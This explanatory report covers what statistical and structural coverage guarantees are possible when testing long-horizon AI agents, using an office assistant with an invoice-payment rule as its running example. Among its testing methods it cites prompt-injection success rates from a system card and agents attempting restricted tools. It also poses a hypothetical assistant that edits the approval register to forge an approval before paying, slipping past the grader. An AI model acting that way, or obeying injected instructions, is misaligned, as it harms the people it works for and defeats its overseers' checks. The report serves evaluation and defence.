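# What coverage guarantees are possible when evaluating long-horizon agent behavior

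## What a guarantee about an agent's behaviour has to state

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by acting, reading the result and acting again. The model produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into tool calls, such as querying a database or sending an email, and passes the results back. The agent's environment is everything the tools can read or change. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness working together. Test results for a model in one harness therefore may not hold for the same model in another.

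Evaluators test an agent by setting it tasks and grading what it does. One complete execution of a task is a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) represents a run as a sequence that starts with the opening prompt and then alternates between the model's responses and the environment's replies until the agent stops. Many papers call this record a trajectory. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run meets some condition. After a few hundred runs without a failure, the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about the thousands of runs that users will start next month. A coverage guarantee is a conclusion about such future runs, together with the assumptions it needs.

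An agent can behave differently each time it runs the same task, so one run without a failure proves little. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and normally picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token. Even then, the output can vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The differences came from server load, which affects how many requests the server processes together in a batch. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then changes the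 sums slightly. Forcing a fixed order made all 1,000 answers match but slowed generation.

An agent's environment also changes, and small differences grow as a run goes on. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, with identical settings. An agent's best and worst repetitions differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended in quite different solutions.

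### An assistant with twelve tools

Suppose a company wants to deploy an office assistant. It has twelve tools: search mail, read mail, send mail, search files, read a file, edit a file, read the calendar, book a meeting, look up a supplier, request an approval, check the approval register, and pay an invoice. It may make up to 200 tool calls per task. It must never pay an invoice without recorded approval.

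Could the company simply test everything? With twelve choices at each of 200 calls there are

$$12^{200} \approx 6.9 \times 10^{215}$$

sequences of tool names, or about $10^{216}$. A billion runs per second since the Big Bang would have got through roughly $4 \times 10^{26}$ of them. Shorter tasks help less than one might hope. Ten calls already allow 62 billion sequences, and Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the cost of one complex run with a frontier model at $5 to $15, so the bill would start at about $310 billion. The count also leaves out everything except the names: which invoice, what amount, what the emails contained.

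The number of possible sequences exaggerates the problem in one way, because a real assistant's behavior falls within a tiny fraction of them. If the assistant picked tools uniformly at random, only about three in 100 million full-length sequences would contain no payment, whereas a real assistant asked to move a meeting makes no payments. This is why sampling can work, and why an evaluator has to consider how probable behaviors are as well as how many there are.

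### Three meanings of "coverage"

Software testers use "coverage", or more precisely "structural coverage", to mean the share of items on a list that their tests have exercised. If the assistant calls each of its twelve tools at least once across 300 test runs, tool coverage is 100%, even if the payment tool ran only once, on an approved invoice.

"Coverage" can also mean how much probability the tests account for. Suppose the next run has a 4% chance of showing a class of behavior that none of the 300 runs showed. That 4% is the missing mass, and the tests cover the other 96%. Unlike tool coverage, this number depends on which tasks users bring and how often they bring them.

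Statisticians also use "coverage" to describe intervals. A procedure that turns test results into an interval for the failure rate has 95% coverage if, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, 95% of the intervals contain the true rate. "Confidence level" is a less confusing name for this.

None of these numbers can substitute for another. The same 300 runs can have 100% tool coverage, cover 96% of the probability and yield a 95% interval, even if the assistant pays an unapproved invoice once in every 500 runs on average. At that rate, there is about a 55% chance that the 300 runs contain no such payment.

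Papers on agents often use more than one of these senses. Bhardwaj proposes coverage scores for tools, decision paths, states, boundaries and models, and also describes a well-known confidence interval as having "exact coverage", both of which are standard usages. Confusing the confidence level with the failure rate is a worse problem. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines a guarantee as a run of bounded length satisfying a property with probability at least $1-\delta$, then describes the property as holding "with confidence $1-\delta$". But $1-\delta$ here is the share of runs that behave well, and confidence would be a second number, about the testing procedure. A guarantee that 99% of runs comply, at 95% confidence, allows one bad run in a hundred, while swapping the two numbers would allow five.

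### From a vague claim to a complete one

"We tested the assistant extensively and it does not pay invoices without approval" is the sort of sentence that appears in a release note. Nobody could say what would refute it, short of a single bad payment, or how much testing it rests on. A complete version is longer:

> This guarantee covers tasks from the same mix as the company's January request log, with each run limited to 200 tool calls. With 95% confidence, the probability that a run includes a payment with no matching entry in the approval register at the time of payment is at most 1 in 1,000. A program checks each run for such payments by comparing the payment ledger with the register.

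The claim has seven parts, and leaving any of them out leaves a question open.

| Part | In the assistant's claim | Open question without it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No payment without a matching approval at that moment | Does an approval entered an hour later count? |
| Time limit | 200 tool calls | How long must the assistant behave? |
| Usage distribution | The mix of tasks in the January log | Probable among which tasks? |
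| Unit | One run | Per tool call, per run, or per month of use? |
| Tolerated failure probability | 1 in 1,000 | How rare is "does not"? |
| Confidence level | 95% | How often would such a procedure mislead? |
| Grader | A program reading the ledger and the register | Who decides that a run failed? |

Computer scientists write the property and its time limit in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies one such logic to text from language models. Its operator G ("always") requires a condition to hold in every state along a path, its operator F ("eventually") requires it to hold in some state, and a threshold on the probability goes in front. The assistant's rule becomes

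$$P_{\ge 0.999}\left[\,\mathrm{G}^{\le 200}\,(\text{pay} \rightarrow \text{approved})\,\right].$$

This means that, with probability at least 0.999, every invoice the agent pays in its first 200 tool calls already has an approval in the register when it is paid. An equivalent statement uses F and requires the probability of reaching an unapproved payment within 200 calls to be at most 0.001.

The time limit is needed because statistical model checking, which estimates or tests such probabilities from sampled runs, requires a yes or no result from every run. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, therefore restrict the basic method to bounded properties, which a finite execution can settle. Without a limit, a finite run can show that the assistant has made an unapproved payment, but not that it never will. When a rule requires the agent to act, a finite run cannot show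 a violation unless there is a deadline. For example, *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* gives the banking rule that whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000, the agent eventually files a report. An agent that has not filed yet has not broken this rule. Adding "within 200 calls" makes both kinds of rule decidable, but the claim then does not cover a bad payment at call 201. A company that later raises the limit to 400 calls needs a new claim.

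Translating the English rule into the right formula is hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying and verifying agent behavior and calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. For the assistant's rule, somebody has to decide whether an approval for €900 covers an invoice for €950, and whether a manager can withdraw an approval.

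An assistant that does nothing never breaks the payment rule. Dantas and colleagues therefore favor a "safe success rate", the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the rule. In one study they review, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey rates this evidence as weak because it comes from a single study, but an evaluator who certifies only that a system is safe will usually also want a claim about its usefulness.

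The grader needs access to the right evidence. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Checking the payment rule also requires the order of events. If the assistant pays at call 50 and obtains the approval at call 60, it has broken the rule, but the final state looks exactly like that of a compliant run. Bhardwaj defines an evaluator as a function of the input and the output, which suits many tasks but leaves out this order. The grader will also make some mistakes, which shift the measured failure rate.

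Once the property is fixed, an evaluator can ask either whether its probability is at least some threshold or what its probability is, in each case at a stated level of confidence. *Dynamic Verification of SystemC with Statistical Model Checking* (2014) describes both questions. The threshold question can fail to produce an answer. If the threshold is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is very close to it, no practical number of runs will show whether the true rate is above or below the threshold. Bhardwaj adds "inconclusive" to pass and fail for such cases.

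The unit is easy to overlook and can change a result enormously. Anthropic published an example in its 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5. The test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning switched on and no additional safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and 13 of the 40 scenarios fell at least once. Half a percent and a third are both correct summaries of the same experiment. (The later Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well or better on every prompt-injection evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so the figures describe a superseded model.)

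A campaign is a still larger unit, made up of many attempts at the same task in deployment. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that tests usually give evidence about single attempts, while the risk that matters often belongs to a campaign. For example, a supplier runs a campaign by resubmitting the same unapproved invoice every morning until somebody pays it. The company cares whether the assistant ever pays it, which can be estimated from a failure rate per run only with further calculation.

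### Chance and choice

What happens in a run is either chance, such as the model's sampling, the server's load or a tool timing out, or choice, such as what a user asks for, what a supplier writes or what an attacker plants in an attachment. *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes* (2024) calls these probabilism and non-determinism. The second term can mislead readers of the agent literature, where "nondeterminism" usually means chance.

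The standard mathematical model for this mixture of choice and chance is the Markov decision process. As *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes it, somebody selects an action in each state, the action fixes a probability distribution over the next states, and the process repeats. Whoever selects the actions may be an adversary. A scheduler is a complete rule for selecting actions, and the system has probabilities in the ordinary sense only once a scheduler is fixed. For the office assistant, everyone who writes to it is collectively the scheduler.

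Suppose the assistant breaks the payment rule in 1 of 10,000 runs on ordinary requests, and in 1 of 20 runs when the inbox contains a forged "urgent" invoice. What is its failure rate? If forgeries turn up in 1% of runs, the answer is

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0006,$$

which meets the target of 1 in 1,000. If they turn up in half of all runs, the answer is 2.5%. If an attacker can put one in every run, it is 5%. The assistant is the same in all three cases. Until somebody specifies the mix, the question has no answer, and the usage distribution belongs in the claim for that reason.

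Running more tests does not help with this. Legay and Delahaye give "a big warning" in their survey that simulation cannot handle models that combine chance with unresolved choice, because you cannot tell from the samples which probability distribution they came from. A test suite always resolves the choices somehow, if only through the habits of the person who wrote the tasks.

An evaluator can commit to a distribution, such as the January log, and accept that the claim no longer applies when the mix changes. Or the evaluator can list the possible choices and claim a limit for the worst of them, which for the assistant means reporting 5% whatever the share of forgeries. The worst-case claim is stronger but covers only the listed choices, and attackers invent new ones. Anthropic's Opus 5 system card warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security" and reports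 additional tests with attackers who adapt to the model.

Other work excludes the problem by assumption. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the failure rate of a tool, such as one that blacks out personal data, and using an upper limit on that rate in a larger calculation. The calculation treats failures as accidents, or requires that the tool's inputs come only from sources an attacker cannot influence. This requirement is reasonable for a tool that reads the company's own ledger, but it would not hold for one that reads incoming mail.

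### From one run to many

Once the claim has a distribution, the failure probability $p$ of a single run leads directly to probabilities for many runs. A run avoids failure with probability $1-p$. If the runs are independent, the probabilities multiply, so $n$ runs all avoid failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

In Anthropic's example of the multiplication step, an agent that succeeds three times in four succeeds in three runs in a row with probability $0.75^3$, or about 42%.

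If $p$ = 1/1,000 for the assistant, the formula gives a 26% chance that 300 test runs reveal the problem, so about three times in four the company would see a clean record. With 3,000 runs, the chance rises to 95%. The same formula gives the chance that the problem occurs in use. Because deployment has a larger $n$, a failure that testing is likely to miss can be almost certain to occur there. If the company deploys the assistant for 10,000 runs a month, the chance of at least one unapproved payment in the first month is above 99.99%, and the average number is about ten.

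If the company wants at most a 5% chance of any unapproved payment in that month, $p$ can be no larger than about 1 in 195,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that rare at least once in testing, the company would need about 584,000 runs, roughly 58 times as many as it plans to run that month. At $5 a run, the testing would cost $2.9 million.

The formula holds when every run draws its task afresh from the usage distribution, with $p$ as the average over tasks. It goes wrong when the same tasks are repeated and differ in difficulty. One coding agent in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. If every task had been equally likely to be solved, the agent would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 52.9%, because it solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The attack data in the Opus 5 system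 card show the same pattern. Single attempts against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so the formula predicts a 38% success rate within fifteen attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

In both cases the formula overstates the chance of at least one success. Dependence between attempts can also make multiplied probabilities understate the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a hidden condition, set once at the start of a campaign, determines the outcome of every attempt. Considered alone, each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, but they all succeed or fail together. If the harmful outcome needs two successes in a row, multiplying the two probabilities gives $r^2$, but the true probability is $r$. At $r$ = 1%, the multiplied figure is too small by a factor of a hundred.

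## Counting which tools, permissions and branches the tests have exercised

To measure structural coverage, the evaluator lists the tools, permissions or program branches that matter and marks each one that appears in at least one test run. The logs often already contain the evidence. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) log every model call, memory access and tool call that an agent makes in answering a user. A short program can then search the log for the call that a test should have produced.

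Listing the tools, permissions and branches to count is the difficult part. If the items are coarse, a handful of runs will cover them all. An item left off the list will never show up as untested.

### Deriving the list from the program

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, take the list from the agent program's own source code. They study workflows in which several agents share the work, each with its own tools, and can hand the conversation to one another. Their method has five steps:

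1. Read the agents, tools, access rules and handoffs out of the code.
2. Draw a graph with agents and tools as its nodes. An edge from an agent to a tool is either "allowed" or "restricted", and an edge between two agents is a delegation.
3. Drop every agent that no chain of delegations from the entry agent can reach. Each remaining agent and edge is an obligation, meaning something the tests have to exercise.
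4. Have a language model write a user message for each obligation, without naming the tool or agent it is aimed at.
5. Run the message and look in the log for a witness, which is a recorded event showing that the obligation occurred. If there is none, the model sees what happened and tries again, up to five times.

Their running example is an airline's customer-service program. A triage agent passes the user to an agent that answers questions or to one that changes seats, and both can pass the user back. Each of the two specialists has one tool, which the other agents may not use. That makes three agents, two allowed edges, four restricted edges and four delegations, or 13 obligations. For a test suite $X$ and a set of obligations $O$, coverage is

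$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,O)=\frac{\left|\{\omega\in O:\ \text{some test } x\in X \text{ witnesses } \omega\}\right|}{|O|}.$$

Kahani and Bagherzadeh compute coverage separately for each of the four kinds of obligation. If the tests trigger the question-answering tool but never the seat-change tool, they have exercised one of the two allowed tools, so allowed-tool coverage is 1/2. Coverage is 1 when there are no obligations of a given kind, so a workflow with no declared restrictions has full restricted-tool coverage even before it is tested.

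For an allowed tool, the witness is the call. Restricted tools are harder to check, because the desired outcome is no call. A test about baggage fees gives the triage agent no reason to change a seat, so a run without a seat change doesn't show what the agent would do if a user pressed for one. The definition therefore requires an explicit event for restricted tools: an attempted call, a rejection by the harness or a recorded refusal.

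The experiment covered ten workflows with 403 obligations. GPT-4.1-mini played the agents, and dummy tools recorded the calls.

| Obligation | Number | Witnessed |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable agents | 49 | no separate figure |
| Allowed tools | 65 | 45 (69%) |
| Delegations | 41 | 31 (76%) |
| Restricted tools | 248 | 23 attempted calls (9%) |

(The paper's abstract gives 54 of 75 allowed tools and 36 of 48 delegations. The counts above are the sums over the ten workflows, and only they bring the total to 403.)

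Most misses had a structural cause. Some tools were two handoffs away from the entry agent, and some specialist agents had overlapping jobs, so requests went to the wrong one. One delegation to a Spanish-speaking agent took four attempts because the first agent kept answering the user itself.

For restricted tools, a higher count means more violations. Six of the ten workflows had at least one. In one of them, a social-media agent that was asked for recent viral posts attempted a web search it had no permission to make. The other 225 restrictions remain unexercised by the definition above, because the experiment counted only attempted calls as witnesses. Each of them held against up to five tempting messages, which is some evidence that agents will respect it, but that evidence comes from one model and a single run of the experiment.

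### Five measures for a single agent

The office assistant has no other agents to delegate to, so its graph has only 13 obligations, one for the agent and one for each of its twelve allowed tools. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay proposes a broader set of five scores, each between 0 and 1.

| Score | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Tools called at least once, divided by tools available | How the agent used the tool; one trivial call is enough |
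| Path | Distinct sequences of actions and tools, divided by an estimate of how many are possible | The content of the calls, such as which invoice |
| State | Number of distinct simplified states seen, on a scale that approaches 1 | Any difference that the simplification removes |
| Boundary | Extremes of tool parameters that the tests tried, divided by all such extremes | Critical values in the middle of the range |
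| Model | Supported language models tested, divided by all supported ones | How thoroughly each was tested, and later updates |

The path score needs an estimate because nobody knows how many paths are possible. One option is a formula from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the tests show $d$ distinct paths, of which $f_1$ occurred once and $f_2$ occurred twice, the estimated total is

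$$d+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Suppose 300 runs of the assistant show 40 paths, 20 of them once and 10 twice. The estimate is 60 and the score is 67%. If run 301 then takes a new path, the estimate rises to 63 and the score falls to 65%. The score drops even though the suite has become more thorough, an effect Bhardwaj acknowledges for small suites.

The state score is $1-e^{-s/\lambda}$, where $s$ is the number of distinct simplified states observed and $\lambda$ is the number the evaluator expected to see. With 100 states observed, the score is 63% if the evaluator expected 100 and 86% if the evaluator expected 50. Bhardwaj points out that setting $\lambda$ takes some testing, which is a drawback because the score is supposed to measure testing.

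The boundary score comes from software testers' habit of trying the smallest and largest inputs first. But if invoices above €10,000 need a second approval, payments of one cent and one million euros do not test the €10,000 threshold. Testing combinations of values is a separate problem.

Bhardwaj also multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so a zero in any of them makes the overall score zero. With full tool and model coverage, 67% for paths, 63% for states and 50% for boundaries, the assistant's tests would score 73% overall. That number is hard to use because it isn't the percentage covered of any actual set of items. An evaluator learns more from the five separate scores, and still more from a list of the items the tests haven't covered.

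### Branches in the software around the model

The harness is ordinary software, so ordinary coverage measures apply to it. A branch is a point where a condition determines what the program does next, such as "if the model has requested a payment, check the register". In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the harness code the developers' own tests exercise in ten popular open-source agents, including the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. They paid special attention to code that depends on the model's output. On average, this code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches.

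On average, the tests ran 44% of those lines and 41% of those branches. Line coverage ranged from 5% in the research agent RD-Agent to 93% in the coding agent Kimi Code, whose developers had built reusable tools for simulating model replies. Xiong and colleagues also labeled 700 sampled branch conditions by hand. The tests had tried every outcome for about a quarter of them and some outcomes for another quarter, and had never reached the remaining half. Full coverage was most common among conditions that enforce a policy (15 of 30) and least common among those that coordinate the agent's work over time (14 of 98), probably because a test has to reconstruct a long history to reach that second kind.

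A test can run a line of code without checking that it works. To measure how much the tests checked, the researchers planted small artificial faults in the code and counted how many made a test fail. On average, only 34% did. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and 26% were in code that the tests ran without failing.

Tests of this kind usually replace the model with scripted replies, so they don't measure how often a real model would request an improper payment. Scripting is an advantage for some rules because the result applies to any model that sends the same request. For example, if the office assistant's harness checks every payment request against the approval register, a tester can script an unapproved request and see whether the harness blocks it. But if the rule exists only in the model's instructions, the harness has no branch for the test to cover.

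### The assistant at full tool coverage

Four short tasks are enough to exercise all twelve of the assistant's tools.

| Task | Tools called |
|---|---|
| Find the supplier's message about a late delivery and answer it | search mail, read mail, send mail |
| Correct the mileage rate in the travel policy | search files, read a file, edit a file |
| Find a free hour on Thursday and book the budget meeting | read the calendar, book a meeting |
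| Get approval for an invoice and pay it | look up a supplier, request an approval, check the approval register, pay an invoice |

A careful evaluator adds a fifth task in which the manager refuses approval, so that the tests include both outcomes of the register check. If the assistant handles all five tasks correctly, tool coverage is 100%, and the assistant has both paid and declined to pay.

At the end of the month, somebody asks the assistant to settle 30 invoices. It checks the register 30 times, finds 29 approvals and requests the missing one. Then it spends 100 calls answering suppliers' questions. The conversation is now too long for the model, so the harness replaces the early part with a summary that includes the words "approvals checked". Starting at call 132, the assistant pays all 30 invoices, although the manager has not yet answered the approval request.

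The five test tasks cannot reveal this failure, even if the evaluator repeats them ten thousand times, because they end after about a dozen calls and the assistant always pays immediately after checking. A path score does not help either, because the same sequence of tools would have been compliant if the manager had approved the last invoice in the meantime. A compliant run can therefore mark that path as covered without revealing the failure.

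In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such defects state-dependent faults, because they cause a failure only after a conversation has reached a particular state. Their testing program, AgentEval, builds its list by talking to the agent. It groups the agent's replies into activities, such as asking for confirmation, and records in a graph which activity follows which. Each test replays the conversation up to a point in the graph and then does something unexpected, such as answering "yes" to an airline agent that has not yet asked whether to cancel the booking. On four benchmark agents, the tests covered an average of 39 to 46 distinct checkpoints per agent. When the researchers gave the test-writing model only a summary of the graph, with no specific points to target, the number fell by 2 to 7.

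Such a test of the assistant would replay the month-end work up to call 131 and leave one approval pending. Somebody still has to think of that situation, or the exploration has to reach it. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, tests generated from explored conversations covered 72% to 95% of a handwritten list of what the agents could do.

### Auditing the benchmarks

Published safety benchmarks are lists too, with scenarios as their items. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) audited three benchmarks for agents that use tools. They used a language model to turn each benchmark case into a rule that would have prevented the failure, such as a check that the agent must make before sending something. An algorithm and a human reviewer reduced these rules to a compact set. The researchers then generated 500 new scenarios per environment by listing plausible sequences of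 tool calls and ways each could go wrong. They added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time as it attempted the new scenarios, and a judge model removed every scenario that the agent handled safely. The "uncovered rate" is the share of the 500 that remained unsafe after the last rule.

Across twelve environments and three older models, the rate ranged from 5.6% to 78%. It was 56% for GPT-4o-mini in one benchmark's email environment. An agent can therefore apply everything that can be learned from a benchmark and still behave unsafely in many situations with the same tools.

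The rate depends heavily on the model, although its name suggests a property of the benchmark. In the same email environment, GPT-5 had an uncovered rate of 9.8%, and a sufficiently careful model would make any benchmark look complete. The rate also depends on the judge. Using a different one lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate from 56% to 46%. Because the generator searches for failures, the rate is a poor guide to how often they would occur in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues do not claim to measure absolute completeness, because the space of unsafe situations is unlimited.

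In one of their cases, which could have come from the office assistant, a user asks an agent to deal with an invoice that arrived by email. The agent replies in the correct thread but takes the payment link from a forwarded message in a different thread. It has used the right tools in the right order, so a tool checklist would not reveal the error.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Most of the evidence on whether coverage predicts fault detection comes from conventional software. Larger test suites tend to cover more code and also find more faults, so a fair comparison has to hold size constant. *Silent Success* (2026) reports that Inozemtseva and Holmes did this with 31,000 suites for five Java systems. They found a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection, and advised against using coverage as a quality target. However, *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot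 Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one large system and a strong one in another. According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), Zhang and Mesbah found that the number of assertions, the statements in a test that check a result, correlates strongly with effectiveness. That is consistent with agent developers' tests running planted faults without detecting them.

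In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the older work with 101,123 tests that language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Certain coverage scores helped indicate which model's tests would catch the bug when the models had seen the correct code, but coverage was unreliable when they had seen the buggy code. Evaluators of a new agent are usually in the second situation, because the agent may already contain the fault the tests are meant to find.

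Code coverage also cannot reveal missing code. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should average the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$ and return −1 if $n$ is larger than $m$. A faulty version omits the check for $n$ larger than $m$, yet two ordinary tests execute every statement in it and pass. The researchers propose measuring coverage of the sentences in the requirements instead, using a language model to judge which test addresses which sentence. In their experiments on small programs, tests aimed at uncovered requirements found 49% and 57% of the faults in two benchmarks, while tests aimed at uncovered lines found 18% and 24%.

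This suggests that an evaluator should put more effort into choosing the items than into raising the percentage. For the assistant, the payment rule gives better items than the tool list does: an approval that is missing, one that belongs to another invoice, one that arrives after the payment is due, and one that the assistant checked long ago.

None of those studies tested agents. Bhardwaj states a proposition that, under "mild regularity conditions", suites with higher agent coverage find at least as many faults on average. The experiments cited in support report tokens, cost and response times for different models, but don't compare suites by the faults they find. The closest to direct evidence comes from Xiong and colleagues, who built a generator that writes tests for uncovered harness code. It found 122 bugs in the agents they studied, 88 of them previously unknown. It also caught 43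 of 250 historical bugs, while the best competing generator caught 2. However, the generator also received guidance on how the parts of a harness fit together, so the extra coverage may not explain the whole difference.

### What a full score proves

A score of 100% means that every item on the list occurred at least once. Suppose each of the assistant's twelve tools fails in one use out of a hundred, independently of the others. If a suite uses each tool once, the probability of no failures is $0.99^{12}$, or 89%. The suite would have full coverage but would usually miss the faults in all twelve tools.

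A low coverage score supports a firmer conclusion than a high one. A suite that never calls the payment tool cannot find a fault in how the assistant makes payments, however many runs it contains. Kahani and Bagherzadeh defend structural coverage mainly because developers can use even an incomplete report to see where their tests provide no evidence, and they make no general claim of safety. This is a good reason to compute coverage before spending money on thousands of sampled runs, but coverage can reveal gaps only among the listed items.

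The list itself can have gaps. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's method, a pair of agent and tool creates no obligation unless someone has declared it allowed or restricted. Their ten workflows happen to have no undeclared pairs, but a handwritten specification easily could. The scheme also has no place for the assistant's most important rule, which is that it may pay invoices only on one condition. The graph has to mark the payment tool as allowed, so any proper payment covers that item, and the condition is not listed anywhere. *Silent Success* makes the general point that testing tools check a claim against whatever cases they receive, without establishing that those are the cases the claim is about. In seven of the nine failures it describes, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed the mismatch.

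Agents may also use resources that nobody declared, such as a password found in a file. Evaluators can search their logs for actions missing from the list and add them, if the logs record files and credentials as well as tool names. For example, if the office assistant's approval register is a spreadsheet on the shared drive, the assistant can use its file-editing tool to enter an approval and then pay the invoice. A log of tool names would contain only listed tools, and a grader that compares payments with the register would find a matching entry.

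## Covering combinations and orderings of test conditions

The assistant may handle a slow approval register correctly and stand firm when a user insists that the manager has already approved an invoice, but it could still pay wrongly when both happen in the same run. A checklist of single conditions would count both as covered after two separate runs. The evaluator has to list combinations of conditions to catch such failures.

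In software testing, a factor is something that varies between tests, and each factor has a short list of values. Suppose the evaluator chooses ten factors for the assistant, with three values each: the approval's state, the register's behavior, the request's wording, the number of invoices, the amount, the supplier's history, where the invoice arrived, the payment tool's reliability, the length of the conversation so far, and the currency. That makes $3^{10}$ = 59,049 combinations. At $5 a run, trying each one once would cost about $295,000.

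### A covering array in full

A covering array is a table of test settings with one row per test and one column per factor. It has strength $t$ if, for any $t$ columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. Mathematicians write CA($N$; $t$, $k$, $v$) for an array of strength $t$ with $N$ rows and $k$ factors that have $v$ values each. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, prints an array of strength 2 with nine rows and four factors. Filled with four of the assistant's factors, it looks like this:

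| Test | Approval | Register | Request | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | answers | neutral | 1 |
| 2 | pending | slow | urgent | 1 |
| 3 | granted | times out | claims approval | 1 |
| 4 | none | slow | claims approval | 5 |
| 5 | pending | times out | neutral | 5 |
| 6 | granted | answers | urgent | 5 |
| 7 | none | times out | urgent | 30 |
| 8 | pending | answers | claims approval | 30 |
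| 9 | granted | slow | neutral | 30 |

Any two columns, such as register and request, contain all nine combinations of their values, so these nine tests cover every pair that the full set of 81 would cover. No smaller array is possible, because two factors with three values each have nine combinations. Valid arrays can be larger. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) includes an example with ten rows for the same problem.

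The table can miss failures that depend on a combination of three values. Suppose the assistant wrongly accepts the user's claim of approval when the register times out and the manager has not approved the invoice. Tests 3, 4 and 7 each contain a different pair of these three conditions, but no test contains all three. In test 3, the register times out and the user claims approval, but the manager has approved the invoice, so paying it does no harm. An array of strength 3 for these four factors would catch the failure, but it needs 27 rows.

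### How a greedy method builds an array

For ten factors there are 45 ways to choose two of them and nine combinations for each choice, which makes 405 pairs of values. Greedy programs add one row at a time until they have covered all of them. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, name several families of such programs. One of them, AETG, works roughly like this:

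1. List all 405 pairs as uncovered.
2. Start a candidate row with the value that occurs in the most uncovered pairs.
3. Go through the other factors in random order, and give each one the value that completes the most uncovered pairs with the values already in the row.
4. Build several dozen candidates this way and keep the one that covers the most new pairs.
5. Cross those pairs off and start the next row.

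Each of the first three rows can cover 45 new pairs, because each can use a fresh value for every factor. Each of the fourth row's ten values then matches the value in one of those rows. The fewest pairs repeat when four values match one row and three match each of the others. Even then, the fourth row repeats 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 pairs, so it covers at most 33 new ones. Because of such overlaps, ten factors need more than nine rows.

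The same procedure explains why arrays grow slowly with the number of factors. A row chosen at random contains any given pair with probability 1/9, so on average it covers a ninth of the pairs that are still uncovered. Some row must do at least as well as the average. If the program always finds one, at most $405 \times (8/9)^N$ pairs remain after $N$ rows, which is less than one pair after 51 rows. In general, a sufficient number of rows is about

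$$v^t \,\ln\!\left[\binom{k}{t} v^t\right].$$

The number of factors $k$ appears only inside the logarithm, so going from ten factors to 1,000 raises the exact version of this calculation from 51 rows to 131. The $v^t$ in front is unavoidable, because any $t$ factors have $v^t$ combinations and a row can show only one of them. Colbourn's 2004 survey gives $v^t$ as the obvious lower limit for this reason. At strength 2, the smallest possible number of rows eventually grows like $(v/2)\log_2 k$.

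The smallest known arrays are much smaller than this calculation requires. The table gives their sizes for ten factors with three values.

| Strength | Rows in smallest known array | Proven lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | 159 | 117 |
| 5 | 483 | 324 |
| 6 | 1,449 | 972 |
| 10 (every setting) | 59,049 | 59,049 |

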